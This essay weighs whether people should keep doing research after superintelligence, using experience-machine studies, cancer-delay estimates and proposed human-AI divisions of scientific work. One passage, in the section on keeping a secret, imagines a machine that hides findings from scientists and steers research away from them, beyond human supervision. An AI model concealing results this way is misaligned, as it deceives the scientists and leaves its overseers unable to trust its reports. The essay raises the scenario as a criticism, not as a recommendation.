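Hedonists would compare how the five years feel to the biologist. If she never learns the truth, working on a question whose answer is hidden from her is as good for her as working on an open one. A fake laboratory could even be better, because its managers could time her breakthroughs to keep her excited, whereas she might study a real enzyme for four years and learn nothing. Hedonists would probably rank the empty signature last, because signing is dull.

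Desire theorists would first ask what she wants. The table assumes that no person has read the machine's answer.

| What she wants | Open question | Sealed answer | Hidden answer | Fake laboratory | Empty signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To understand the enzyme | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if she studies the result |
| To be the first person to understand it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if she studies it before anyone else |
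| To find something no machine has found | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| To do what no machine could have done | No | No | No | No | No |

With a hidden answer or a fake laboratory, she might believe that she had all four, but on the standard theory that belief doesn't help her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a variant, subjective desire-satisfactionism, on which believing is enough. Someone who accepts this variant should judge the deceptions much as a hedonist does.

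If an objective list contains only knowledge and achievement, then the open question, the sealed answer and the hidden answer are equally good for the biologist, because she works equally hard in all three cases and reaches the same true explanation. In the fake laboratory, she reaches a false explanation. Solving a puzzle that somebody invented may be an achievement, but she is mistaken about what she has achieved.

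So someone who believes that hiding the answer is worse for her than sealing it needs to add an item to the list, such as honest relationships or control over one's own life. Or they could say that the operators wronged her without making her life worse. A burglar who reads a stranger's diary and puts it back has wronged the stranger, even if nothing in the stranger's life changes.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives an example that supports the longer list. A businessman is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Most people feel that his life is worse than that of an equally happy man who really is loved and respected. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgments distort comparisons between a real life and an imitation,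 because the real life also does more good for the world. This distortion can't explain a preference for the sealed answer over the hidden one, because the biologist contributes the same knowledge in both cases. But people might still be reacting to the operators' lie instead of judging how well her life goes.

### Saving ignorance for later

A reserved problem is a question that machines could answer but leave for people. Bostrom has offered a reason to reserve some. When Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, asked him whether he would like to know the answers to the eternal questions of philosophy, he said that he was curious, but that people who lived extremely long lives might not want to use up all the mysteries at once. If they spread them out, they would still have things to discover hundreds or thousands of years later. He suggested that ignorance might become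 "a scarce commodity", like the last few bottles of a champagne vintage, which people save for a special occasion.

Answering a question is like opening a bottle in that people can do it whenever they like but can't undo it. A society that doesn't yet know how much it will care about making discoveries therefore has a reason to leave some questions unanswered until it finds out. Fairness is another reason, since people who answered every question in the first decade would leave none for those born in the second.

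How scarce ignorance becomes depends on whether one person or everyone has to be ignorant. Everyone is born not knowing how enzymes work, and a reader who looks up the answer ends only her own ignorance. Keeping the answer in a sealed file is enough to preserve that kind of ignorance. But if the biologist wants to learn something that nobody knows, each question can be answered only once, and whoever answers it removes the chance for everyone else. Bostrom's suggestion is therefore easiest to carry out for people who just want to find things out for themselves.

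However, reserving problems for humans may defeat its own purpose. A pioneer goes where nobody has been, and it seems strange to call the biologist a pioneer if the machine had to take care not to get there first. Reserving problems so that humans can be generous raises a similar worry. It would be grotesque for a lifeguard to leave a child struggling in the water so that a passing swimmer could have the satisfaction of a rescue.

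The lifeguard's case is worse than the biologist's because the child suffers while waiting to be rescued, whereas nobody has to suffer while a question about an obscure enzyme stays open. The value of a rescue also comes almost entirely from the child's need, but the biologist's explanation gives her and her readers an understanding they would want even if they had no use for it.

Whether the biologist with the open question is a pioneer depends on what the word requires. Climbers generally consider Gangkhar Puensum, in Bhutan, the highest unclimbed mountain, and it remains unclimbed largely because Bhutan bans mountaineering. If Bhutan lifted the ban, the first people on the summit would be pioneers in the ordinary sense, even though a government had kept everyone else off and a helicopter might have reached the top sooner. The biologist is in the same position, since nobody has found the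 mechanism before her.

If a machine has already found an answer and sealed it, a biologist may still be the first person to find it by her own efforts, and the first to know it, but the machine found it before her. If pioneering means finding something before anyone or anything else, the objection applies to the sealed answer but not to the open question, which the machine has not answered. If it means finding what humanity could not otherwise have had, neither case counts as pioneering, because people could have asked the machine.

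It may be difficult to keep a question open, though. A superintelligence that has studied a thousand similar enzymes might be able to infer how this one works as soon as anybody mentions it. Its owners would have to forbid it to think about the enzyme, and perhaps about drugs and diseases that would reveal the mechanism. They also couldn't ask it to check that the problem was solvable or suitably difficult, since it might have to solve the problem to find out. If the biologist wanted to be sure of being the first to solve a problem, she would have to choose one that no machine had checked, and accept a greater risk of wasting five years on it.

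### The experience machine

The fake laboratory is a modest version of the experience machine, a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she is actually floating in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life. He inferred that they care about more than how their lives feel, and therefore that hedonism is false.

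Yorke lists three reasons Nozick gave for refusing: people want to do things, not just seem to do them; they want to be a certain kind of person; and they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. Nozick also described a result machine, which produces in the world whatever result its user would have produced. He thought people would refuse this as well, because it would live their lives for them. The biologist with the empty signature has something close to a result machine, because true explanations appear under her name without her doing any of the work.

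Yorke finds these reasons unconvincing. He compares someone who assembles a car from a kit for fun with someone who uses the machine to have the same experience. The only difference is that the first person ends up with a car, which hardly matters in a world where anyone can have one by wishing for it. But research doesn't end with a product like that. After five years of real research, the biologist understands the enzyme, whereas after five years in the fake laboratory she has a false theory.

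Nozick guessed what people would choose, and philosophers later tested his guess. Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse the machine because they prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency known as status quo bias. In a study published in 2010, he reversed the story by asking people to imagine that they were already in the machine. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's version, a man comes to your door, apologetically explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard gave each of 72 American undergraduates one of three descriptions of the life that awaited them outside.

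Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). In his story, a stranger named Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked 82 people which choice would be best for Boris himself, and another 79 about Nozick's original case.

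In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) pointed out that Boris would also be much happier in the machine, so someone who valued reality could still choose the machine for him because they valued pleasure more. Rowland therefore gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy in or out of it.

| Study | The choice | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
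| Weijers | Whether to enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or wake up in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or wake up as a multimillionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or wake up to a life that the story doesn't describe | 46% |
| Weijers | Boris, who would enjoy the machine much more | 54.5% |
| Rowland | Boris, who would be equally happy in either | 10% |

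These results rule out the simplest reading of Nozick, on which people refuse the machine because nothing could make up for losing reality. The 16% is also hard to interpret. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the people who refused Nozick's machine ignored the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Others cited responsibilities to their families, which are a good reason to stay in the real world but don't concern their own well-being.

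*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still challenges the idea that refusing the machine shows that people value reality, and cites risk aversion and status quo bias. But bias may not fully explain De Brigard's results. Someone who left the machine would lose every friend and place she had known, and could reasonably want to keep them. The disagreement among his participants is also awkward for both sides. If only pleasure mattered to them, it is unclear why half would leave a life they knew for an unknown one in Monaco, unless they expected to enjoy it more.

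The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes two criticisms of Rowland's apparently strong evidence for Nozick. It calls the study seriously flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this complaint and asked people to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. The second criticism is harder to answer. When both lives are equally happy, people lose no happiness by choosing reality, so even someone who is almost sure that hedonism is true should choose it in case they're wrong. The study therefore can't show how much happiness people would give up for reality.

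The experiments suggest that many people would trade the truth for enough happiness, but that few would give it up for nothing. Anyone who wants to hide the answer from the biologist therefore has to show that she would be much less happy with a sealed answer. The grief of mathematicians in 2026 is some evidence that she would be, but the grief may fade as people adapt.

The experiments also leave out cases where people haven't consented. In Nozick's story people choose whether to plug in, and Boris knows that he is choosing. Nobody asked participants whether it would be acceptable for scientists to put people into the machine without telling them, a case much closer to the hidden answer and the fake laboratory. A person who would accept a pleasant illusion for herself may still object to having it imposed on her.

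According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 53% of people accepted when Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven offered a hypothetical pill that would make them feel better without changing what they perceive, compared with 29% for the machine. A biologist who took such a pill could know that nobody needed her and feel fine about it, without a fake laboratory. Some people would find that sad, since her feelings would no longer fit her situation.

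### A little control

The biologist might accept a much smaller role than any of these, as long as she had some say in the result. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied a related question in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). People often abandon an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. In three studies, participants earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between making their own and using those of an algorithm that experts had built.

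Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when the experimenters severely restricted the modifications, and the size of the allowed change made little difference. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily greater control.

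The evidence does not show that a research institute could keep its scientists content by letting each of them adjust a detail. The participants wanted accurate forecasts because they were paid for accuracy, and an algorithm was a means to that. They had not spent their lives hoping to contribute to forecasting. They also had real control, since their adjustments changed the forecast and could change their pay.

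If people are about as satisfied with a little control as with a lot, their satisfaction isn't evidence of how much they have, and it might not even be evidence that they have any. In many American lifts, the button that closes the doors does nothing for ordinary passengers, who press it anyway and see the doors close a few seconds later. If surveyed, they would probably say the button worked well. To find out whether it does, someone would have to time the doors on trips with and without pressing it.

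To learn whether the biologist's signature matters, an institute would also have to look at what happened when she refused to sign. Asking her in a questionnaire whether she felt involved would be easier and would probably produce a more flattering result. Token control is therefore a tempting substitute for real control, because managers could reduce a scientist's influence a little every year without making anyone noticeably less satisfied.

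Even a small amount of control has some value, however. Suppose the machines are going to study 50 enzymes over the next year and the biologist chooses the order. Her choice has a small effect on the research, and if she knows how small, she has no false beliefs about her role. It would be misleading, though, for her employers to describe this choice as leading the research.

### Banning the machines

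Suits's closing vision shows how an illusion of usefulness could arise without anyone in charge of it. In the passage Mitchell quotes, some Utopians begin to think that their lives are hardly worth living if those lives are only games. So they persuade themselves that houses built by people are more valuable than houses built by computers. They then persuade others and pass laws against using the computers. Eventually everybody believes that carpentry and science are "vitally necessary tasks", and people play games only to fill the gaps between them.

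Yorke calls this the downfall of Utopia and compares the Utopians' self-delusion to life in the experience machine. He says they fear the fate shown in the Grasshopper's vision, where people who become convinced that they have only been playing games vanish on the spot, because their whole lives now seem "a mere stage play or empty dream". According to Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020), the philosopher Deborah Vossen thinks that Suits leaves his readers with a choice between delusion and oblivion. She looks for a way out in the experience of being "in the zone", completely absorbed in an activity. The biologist may well have this experience on a good day in the laboratory, but it helps her less when she stops work and wonders what the day was for.

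Suits calls the Utopians deluded, but their ban on using the computers makes one of their beliefs true, because people who want houses then need carpenters. Science is more complicated because the Utopians had already acquired all the knowledge there is. Biologists would be repeating work that anyone could look up, unless the Utopians had also lost or destroyed the records. In that case people would need biologists again, as they did before the machines, because nobody else would know how to treat the sick.

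Scientists can be made to feel needed either by misleading them about whether they are or by changing the world so that they are. Togelius, who would rather wait longer for a cure for cancer than let machines take over science, is openly proposing something like the second. People can debate his proposal because they know what they would be giving up. The Utopians' descendants have forgotten that there was ever a choice, so they can't debate their ban and wouldn't think to repeal it even if a plague broke out.

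### Who could keep the secret

Suits's Utopians deceive themselves over a long period, until nobody remembers the computers. A society that still used its superintelligence for medicine or transport couldn't forget it this way, so somebody would have to deliberately hide the answer from the biologist.

If people did the hiding, they would have to be very discreet. Suppose that 100 people know the truth and that each has one chance in 1,000 of revealing it in any given year. The probability that nobody talks during the biologist's five years is

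0.999^(100 × 5) ≈ 0.61

so there is about a 39% chance that she or her readers find out. Over a 40-year career, the probability that the secret survives falls to about 2%. The people who kept it would also have to avoid using the answer, since a drug that worked by an officially unknown mechanism would make her suspicious. Even a hedonist should be wary of this plan, because a scientist who learns that her career was a charade may be more unhappy than one who knew from the beginning that the answer was in a file.

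A machine could keep the secret better than people, who would probably leak it. It could leave the answer out of every report and steer other research away from it, and no human would need to know. But then no one could supervise the deception or tell how much else the machine was concealing. People who check a superintelligence depend on it to report honestly what it has found, and its owners would have trained it to lie whenever it judged that the truth would make someone feel useless.

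Hiding answers would also harm scientists whom nobody was deceiving. A biologist has the same evidence whether her question is open or its answer is hidden, namely that a machine's owners have told her nobody knows. If she learns that owners sometimes lie about this out of kindness, she has reason to doubt them even when they are telling the truth. Open questions would lose part of their value, and her colleagues' congratulations would become harder to believe.

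In his conversation with Bi, Bostrom imagines that a robot secretly replaces a child's parent and nobody can tell the difference. He says that people who care about truth in relationships might count the replacement as a loss even if nobody notices it. Truth also matters in relationships between scientists. When one of them reports a finding, the others assume that she believes it and would tell them if she knew it wasn't new.

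Citizens couldn't openly authorise such a deception either. If a parliament voted to hide answers from scientists, the scientists would hear about the vote. The policy would work only if most people didn't know about it, so those affected could neither consent to it nor vote it out.

Scientists could get some of the same effect without being deceived. In a clinical trial, patients agree that they may receive a placebo and that they will not learn which treatment they are getting until the end. Scientists could similarly agree to work on a list of problems, some open and some already solved, without knowing which were which. The biologist would spend five years not knowing whether she was the first to find the mechanism. She would lose the certainty that the hidden answer was meant to give her, but she would have a real chance of being first, and she would learn at the end whether she was.

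## What it costs to keep people in research

A society loses little by reserving an obscure enzyme for a biologist, but stopping AI from finding a cure for cancer would harm people who have the disease. When Julian Togelius told the NeurIPS panel that automating all of science was evil, the first question was what he would do if AI could find such a cure. According to *In defence of the human agency* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, he was willing to accept some people still dying of cancer if that kept humans from losing their meaning in life. When he repeated his protest on social media, most replies called him evil.

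### Who would bear the cost

The post defends Togelius by comparing "curing cancer" to "think of the children", a phrase people use to end arguments because nobody can oppose the goal. It argues that a society that automates research for the sake of cancer patients will end up automating all intellectual work, leaving people to live like healthy, well-kept pets.

One reader objected that the comparison fails because people who talk about curing cancer really do want to cure it, and added that Togelius's side is the one asking for prohibitions. Both points are fair, but the worry about scope remains, because curing cancer is a reason to automate cancer research but not topology.

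Other readers asked who would be harmed by the delay. One of them could understand someone accepting a higher risk of cancer in return for a more meaningful life, but objected to imposing that choice on others. Togelius's position imposes it on people who gain little from it. Most people who die of cancer are old, while the young researchers he was defending have the most to gain from a future in science.

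Another reader sympathized somewhat with Togelius and thought a few more cancer deaths might be a lesser evil than humanity losing its sense of purpose. But the reader pointed out that most people never do cancer research or other intellectually satisfying work. To them cancer is only a danger, and people with crushing jobs they can't control can only gain from a cure. The post's author replied that such workers have ambitions and pride too, and that robots may soon take their jobs and leave them with no safety net. That is a good reason to protect workers' incomes and their say in how society is run, but keeping biologists in research would do neither.

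### Counting the deaths

A simple formula gives the size of the cost:

deaths from delay = years of delay × yearly deaths × share the cure would prevent

The latest official estimate, in IARC's *Global cancer statistics 2024* (2026), is that 9.8 million people died of cancer in 2024. (IARC is the International Agency for Research on Cancer.) If a cure would prevent half of those deaths, each month of delay costs about 408,000 lives. The result for other assumptions is:

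| Delay | Cure prevents 10% | Cure prevents 50% | Cure prevents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 82,000 | 408,000 | 735,000 |
| One year | 980,000 | 4.9 million | 8.8 million |
| Ten years | 9.8 million | 49 million | 88 million |

A cure would take time to reach every patient, but this matters less than it seems to. If hospitals take twenty years to adopt the cure and the discovery comes a year late, every hospital adopts it a year late, so the delay causes as many deaths as it would if adoption were immediate. The formula assumes that yearly deaths stay constant, however. *WHO calls for urgent action* (WHO and IARC, 2026) projects that new cases will nearly double by 2050, so a delay in the 2040s would probably cause more deaths.

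The least well-supported number is the share of deaths that a cure would prevent. The American Cancer Society quotes Hyuna Sung, who led the work on the new estimates, as saying that nearly half of cancer deaths could be avoided by reducing known risk factors, and that early detection and timely treatment could prevent many more. People already die because they don't benefit from what science has discovered. Some of them would miss out on a new cure for the same reasons, such as living far from a hospital that could provide it.

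Even so, it is hard for Togelius to dismiss the number of deaths that a delay could cause. The world has roughly 8 million researchers, so delaying a cure that prevents half of cancer deaths by one year would lead to more than one death for every two researchers. The same delay would give each person in the world, on average, about a 1 in 1,700 chance of dying from a cancer that the cure would have prevented. Mountaineers accept higher risks on the most dangerous peaks, but they choose those risks for themselves, while delaying the cure would also put other people at risk.

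A permanent ban on full automation would delay treatments for cancer, then for dementia, and then for whatever disease came next. Togelius's position could be defended on the grounds that a delay happens once, whereas people would keep their place in science for ever, but these repeated delays weaken that defence.

### When people slow research down

The formula matters only if keeping people involved delays the cure. Suppose a machine can propose new drugs in minutes and a laboratory takes six months to test each batch. A committee that spends a month choosing the next batch while the laboratory tests the current one causes no delay. If the committee has to see the results before it can choose, it adds a month to every round.

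In much of today's science, the bottleneck is already outside the stages that AI has made faster. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined data on how scientists use AI with a survey of scientists, and found that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. Of the 637 scientists surveyed, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and did not measure the backlogs directly.

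Cancer research fits this pattern. *AI After Drug Development*, an interview with Mahajan, who works for a company that uses AI to develop cancer therapies, starts from the premise that finding drug candidates isn't what holds up new treatments. If so, patients lose little when a human takes an extra week to find a candidate, because it would have had to wait in a queue anyway.

But a queue also makes it more important to test the right things. Suppose a laboratory can test ten compounds a month. If 1 in 1,000 of the compounds people choose works, the laboratory will need 100 months on average to find one that does. If a machine chooses and 1 in 100 works, it will need 10 months. Leaving the choice to people therefore delays the discovery by seven and a half years. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes a similar point, that AI can improve the design of the next experiment even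 where physical experiments limit the pace of research. So when the laboratory is the bottleneck, patients don't wait longer because people think slowly, but they do wait longer if people choose worse compounds. People could still decide that the laboratory should work on cancer and let the machine pick the compounds.

In *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Anthropic's economists estimate how much automation could speed up different fields. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that if AI did every part of research except the physical work, output on the same budget would rise 15 to 16 times in some computational fields but only three to four times in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry. Researchers in the laboratory sciences spend about 40% of their time on physical work. Even if every chemist used today's AI, the modelled gain in chemistry would be 1.41 times.

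These estimates allow a rough guess at how many deaths a ban on full automation would cause. Suppose that finding the cure would take 28 years at the pace of research without AI. At 1.4 times that pace it would take 20 years, and at 3.5 times it would take 8. If the cure prevents half of all cancer deaths, the 12-year difference would mean about 59 million more deaths. The real difference could be much smaller, because people assisted by better AI would also speed up, and because the model leaves out the quality of the hypotheses and some costs of equipment and materials.

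The delay from keeping people in research could also be larger, since the physical work may not stay slow. Semafor predicts that humanoid robots will take over tasks such as handling mice and slicing tissue, letting laboratories run day and night. Hall quotes James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, who says that automation still works mostly for some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder with animals. If robots overcome those limits, waiting for people will more often slow the research, because less of that wait will overlap with slow physical work.

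### Four policies and their cost

There are several ways to keep people in research, and they delay the cure for cancer by very different amounts. The cancer objection treats them as a single choice. The table continues the example in which machines would find the cure in 8 years, and assumes that a required human step adds six months.

| Policy | How it could delay the cure | Delay | Extra deaths |
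|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid full automation | People stay in charge of all research | 12 years | 59 million |
| Require a human step in every project | Projects wait for a person | 6 months | 2.5 million |
| Let human and machine science run side by side | Human projects compete for laboratories | None if the cure has priority | None |
| Reserve only questions with no urgent use | A reserved question turns out to matter | None expected | Few |

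**Forbidding full automation** is the policy closest to what Togelius wants. The objection is also strongest against it, because it works by preventing machines from doing the work that would save the patients. He could exempt medicine, but drug discovery draws on chemistry, statistics and computing, so the exemption would have to be broad. The ban would then cover little except questions with no urgent use.

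**A required human step** sounds more modest, and while machines still make many mistakes it may save time overall, because an error caught at a desk doesn't waste a year in the laboratory. Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports Codreanu's view that people will need to validate results at least in the short and medium term. With a superintelligence, the step would still delay research but would catch few errors.

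The wait could also grow. If reviewers can handle 1,000 projects a year and machines start 1,200, the queue grows by 200 a year. After five years 1,000 projects are waiting, and a new one has to wait a year. By then the objection is almost as strong as it is against a ban. A rule that let people do their part during the clinical trial, and let the project continue if they were late, would avoid most of the delay, but the step would no longer be a requirement.

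One LessWrong reader suggested **running human and machine science side by side**. The reader saw no reason to stop existing research just because a machine might cure cancer, and thought it would be mad to drop that research before the machine had proved itself. Under this policy, patients would not have to wait for a human to finish, so no lives would be lost to the delay. Togelius would probably still find it disappointing, because the machines would usually finish first.

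Human and machine science could still compete for resources. If laboratory capacity limited the speed of research and human projects took 1% of what the cancer programme needed, the eight-year search would last about a month longer, and about 400,000 more people would die. Urgent machine research should therefore get priority for laboratories, materials and trial volunteers. This would inconvenience human scientists but not exclude them.

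**Reserving only questions with no urgent use** would keep some discoveries for people, for those who value them, and leave cancer to the machines. The difficulty is knowing which questions are useless. Number theory had hardly any practical use until cryptographers built much of internet security on it. Suppose a society reserves 1,000 questions for ten years, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of hiding a treatment that would save 100,000 lives a year. The expected cost is

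1,000 × 0.000001 × 100,000 × 10 = 1,000 lives

With a chance of one in 10,000, the expected loss would be 100,000 lives. A society that wanted to keep this loss low would reserve questions for humans only in fields far from medicine, and would stop reserving a question as soon as anyone saw a possible use for the answer. Some risk would remain, because people may not see how an answer is useful until they have it.

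The last two policies also raise fewer problems of consent. A patient can't opt out of a ban on research that would have saved her, but she loses nothing when somebody else chooses to study a question a machine could answer.

### Using a treatment before anyone understands it

Heidari and Mohseni want research to remain human-led, so they face the same objection. In their version, individuals may have good reasons to do science for the sake of understanding, but funders have no good reason to pay for slower science when faster science would save lives.

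People who want to keep humans in research mainly reply that society can use a treatment first and understand it later. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding it. If a clinical trial shows that a drug developed by a machine works, hospitals can give it to patients at once. Researchers would record the finding as verified but not yet understood, and give priority to explaining it.

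They add that using something nobody understands also has a drawback: people become less able to foresee and correct its effects. This is a reason to study the drug, but only a weak reason to withhold it from someone who will otherwise die within the year.

Using a treatment first and understanding it later removes the delay between finding it and giving it to patients, but doesn't help patients whose treatment doesn't exist yet. Heidari and Mohseni also recommend that researchers choose the hypotheses, adopt only methods they understand and keep the final judgment on what results mean. They call these default safeguards that each field can adapt. A field that followed them closely would still need human work in every project, which could delay the discovery of new treatments.

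They accept this, and propose an urgent-need track for research in which speed matters so much that people should skip the work of understanding. Machines could then do all of the investigation and interpretation. Heidari and Mohseni set four conditions:

1. The stakes are exceptional.
2. The people affected, or their legitimate representatives, decide on the suspension through a democratic process.
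3. They disclose it.
4. The results get priority for later understanding.

Humans would still direct the research. Heidari and Mohseni argue that societies will sometimes choose speed over understanding regardless of the rules, and that a formal track at least allows people to review those decisions.

The scope of the exception depends on what "exceptional" means. WHO and IARC estimate that cancer kills more than 26,000 people a day, which would seem to qualify. Cardiovascular disease kills even more, and many other diseases kill hundreds of thousands a year. If all of them qualify, the exception covers much of medical research. Limiting it to sudden emergencies such as pandemics would make cancer patients wait because their disease kills a similar number of people every year, and it's hard to see why that should count against them. The broader reading is therefore better, even though it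 limits human-led research mainly to fields where nobody's life is at stake.

Democratic decisions also take time. If a parliament debated for a month before letting machines take over a search for the cure, and the search was on hold until the vote, the delay could cause 408,000 deaths. Parliaments could avoid this by deciding in advance which kinds of research machines may take over, and reviewing the list every few years.

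### Money and talent

Heidari and Mohseni concede that their replies don't fully remove the cost. Money spent on having people understand results that already work can't also fund new ones. They think understanding is worth the expense.

If a society paid 100,000 people $100,000 a year each to study what machines have found, it would spend $10 billion a year, not counting laboratories. The same money could buy more machine research, or more of the screening and timely treatment that already prevent cancer deaths. So even if the human research delayed nothing, funding it would mean that some people died whom the money could have saved.

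Money spent on human researchers could be spent on saving lives instead, but so could money spent on museums, football stadiums and films. Someone who thinks it wrong to pay a biologist while cancer patients are dying should also object to paying an orchestra. Few people think a society must spend everything it has on saving lives. The comparison suggests, though, that human research should compete for money with culture and education once machines do the urgent work, because its results would no longer justify a share of the health budget.

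Keeping talented people in research takes more away from other work now than it would after superintelligence. A gifted biologist who spends five years on a problem that a machine has already solved might otherwise have run clinical trials, and too few people today can do that well. Once machines can run the trials better than she can, patients lose much less when she works on the solved problem instead. They could still lose something if she persuades volunteers to join a trial of her own drug when the machine has a better one.

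## Proposed divisions of work between people and machines

A society that pays for some human research has to decide which parts of it people should do. One rule is to give each task to whoever does it better, but people would then have less to do each time the machines improved. Heidari and Mohseni want a division that would hold even if machines did everything better. They propose a test with two parts for any task that a researcher might hand to AI:

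1. **Human understanding.** Researchers may delegate the task only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and will keep the skills to do so.
2. **Human direction.** Accountable people keep the judgments about which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

The argument for people continuing to understand science is that understanding is valuable for its own sake and helps them catch failures. The argument for people directing science is based on self-government.

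The test is how a use of AI affects people, so the same program can pass in one case and fail in another. An experienced chemist who asks AI to suggest methods loses little, as long as she understands a method before she adopts it. A first-year student who asks for the same help may never learn to find methods without it.

### One project from question to review

Suppose a biologist and her doctoral student want to know how a bacterium survives an antibiotic. Heidari and Mohseni apply their test to phases of research that they adapt from CRediT, a list of contributor roles that many publishers use. For this project, their advice comes to roughly the following:

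| Phase | What the machine may do | What people must answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Search the literature and suggest hypotheses | A named researcher has her own reasons for pursuing this question and real power to reject the machine's suggestions |
| Choosing the method | Suggest methods and criticise her choice | She understands the method well enough to judge whether it fits |
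| Investigation | Carry out steps that contribute little to understanding | She can explain and defend the result |
| Validation | Rerun analyses, test code, find and fix errors | She understands the work and any correction that affects the result |
| Interpretation | Offer alternative readings | A named author defends each conclusion |
| Writing | Polish and expand an argument the authors have worked out | The authors can defend every claim |
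| Peer review | Check statistics, code and references | A reviewer whom the editor knows by name grasps the central argument and answers for the recommendation |

A machine can do more of the investigation in some fields than in others. In a systematic review of published studies, researchers gain understanding mainly from the synthesis, so a machine can find and screen the papers. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people she studies is the method, so a machine that replaced her would be doing different research.

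Scientists can delegate the most in validation, because checking that a result reproduces adds no new understanding. A machine can correct a mislabelled axis on a biologist's graph, since she can defend her claim without studying the correction. But if it finds an error that changes her result, she can't defend the claim unless she knows what went wrong.

The student has stricter rules. She works without AI when choosing questions, reading the core papers, running experiments, diagnosing her mistakes and interpreting results, until senior colleagues judge that she can do these things herself. She may still use AI as a tutor. As she becomes more competent, she can delegate more, just as senior scientists already leave most of the laboratory work to others.

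For Heidari and Mohseni, human peer review would still have a purpose once machines find errors better than people do, because they also want it to test whether other people can understand a paper and whether it matters to them. A machine might correctly predict that experts could follow the biologist's argument, but no expert would have followed it yet.

### Labels for results that nobody understands

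The machine might instead discover that a compound defeats the bacterium's defences, although nobody can say why. Once trials had shown that the compound worked, doctors could use it, and the biologist could publish it as a verified finding. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules to keep such results from passing as understood:

- Authors who report a result that AI found state whether any human can explain why it holds.
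- Authors whose argument relies on a finding that nobody understands say so.
- Funders pay people to explain these findings, and institutions give them credit for it as research.
- People start with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings on which many others depend, and findings that bear on what society should pursue.

A warning that says only that a paper relies on findings nobody understands could soon appear on almost every paper. Suppose 10% of a field's findings are ones nobody understands, and each paper relies on a random selection of the field's findings. A paper that relies on five findings then has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of relying on at least one that nobody understands. For a paper that relies on thirty, the chance is 96%. Readers would learn more if authors named the finding and said which of their conclusions would fail without it.

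A yes-or-no label also suits some results badly. Alpöge can outline the Riemann proof but hasn't mastered large parts of it. Even if he had, one person can't contest a proof the way a community can. A better label would list which parts people can explain and how many people can explain each.

Others can at least test these labels. If the biologist claims to understand why the compound works, a colleague can question her at a conference.

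### Training, funding and examinations

Universities reward researchers for publishing papers, which machines can now write. Heidari and Mohseni propose that universities judge researchers on a few works they choose, and give more credit for review articles, textbooks and teaching. They also want mentoring to count in hiring and promotion. Universities would measure mentoring by former students' independent work, jobs and letters, because AI makes it easy to inflate the number of papers a supervisor co-writes with students.

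Doctoral students would defend their methods aloud, perform analyses live and criticise work they hadn't seen before. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* argues that doctoral programmes are one of the main ways a discipline reproduces itself, because students learn there to recognise a good question and to tell which results need more work.

Heidari and Mohseni recommend that funders ask applicants for a plan stating which phases will use AI and how the team will continue to understand and direct the work, treat mentoring time as a legitimate cost, and keep a wide range of questions open. They also recommend open or publicly governed AI models, because a few companies' design choices could otherwise make some questions easier to pursue than others.

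The live examinations would probably work best after superintelligence, because an examiner can see what the student does. The measures of mentoring would work less well, because former students could also use AI to write their independent papers, and few might find research jobs if laboratories no longer needed staff. Universities could instead judge a supervisor by how well her students do in the examinations.

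### What other proposals keep for people

Other proposals reserve different tasks for people, often for reasons that depend on what machines can't yet do. In *AI and authorship*, Branas and Levine (2026) want people to supply the original research question and make the final judgment of the evidence. They are more permissive than Heidari and Mohseni about the middle of a project, where they let AI generate hypotheses, select methods, write code and analyse data. But they are stricter about the research question, which they forbid a machine to "seed". Heidari and Mohseni let a machine suggest the question if a person adopts it for reasons she can state.

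Heidari's account of how she and Mohseni wrote their paper shows how hard this line is to draw. She says that Claude recommended building the framework on a single principle and that the wording of the two-part test came from its suggestions. She made the decisions and can defend them, which is what Heidari and Mohseni ask of an author. To apply Branas and Levine's rule, an editor would have to decide whether Claude's recommendation was help with design, which the rule allows, or part of the initial conceptualization, which it doesn't.

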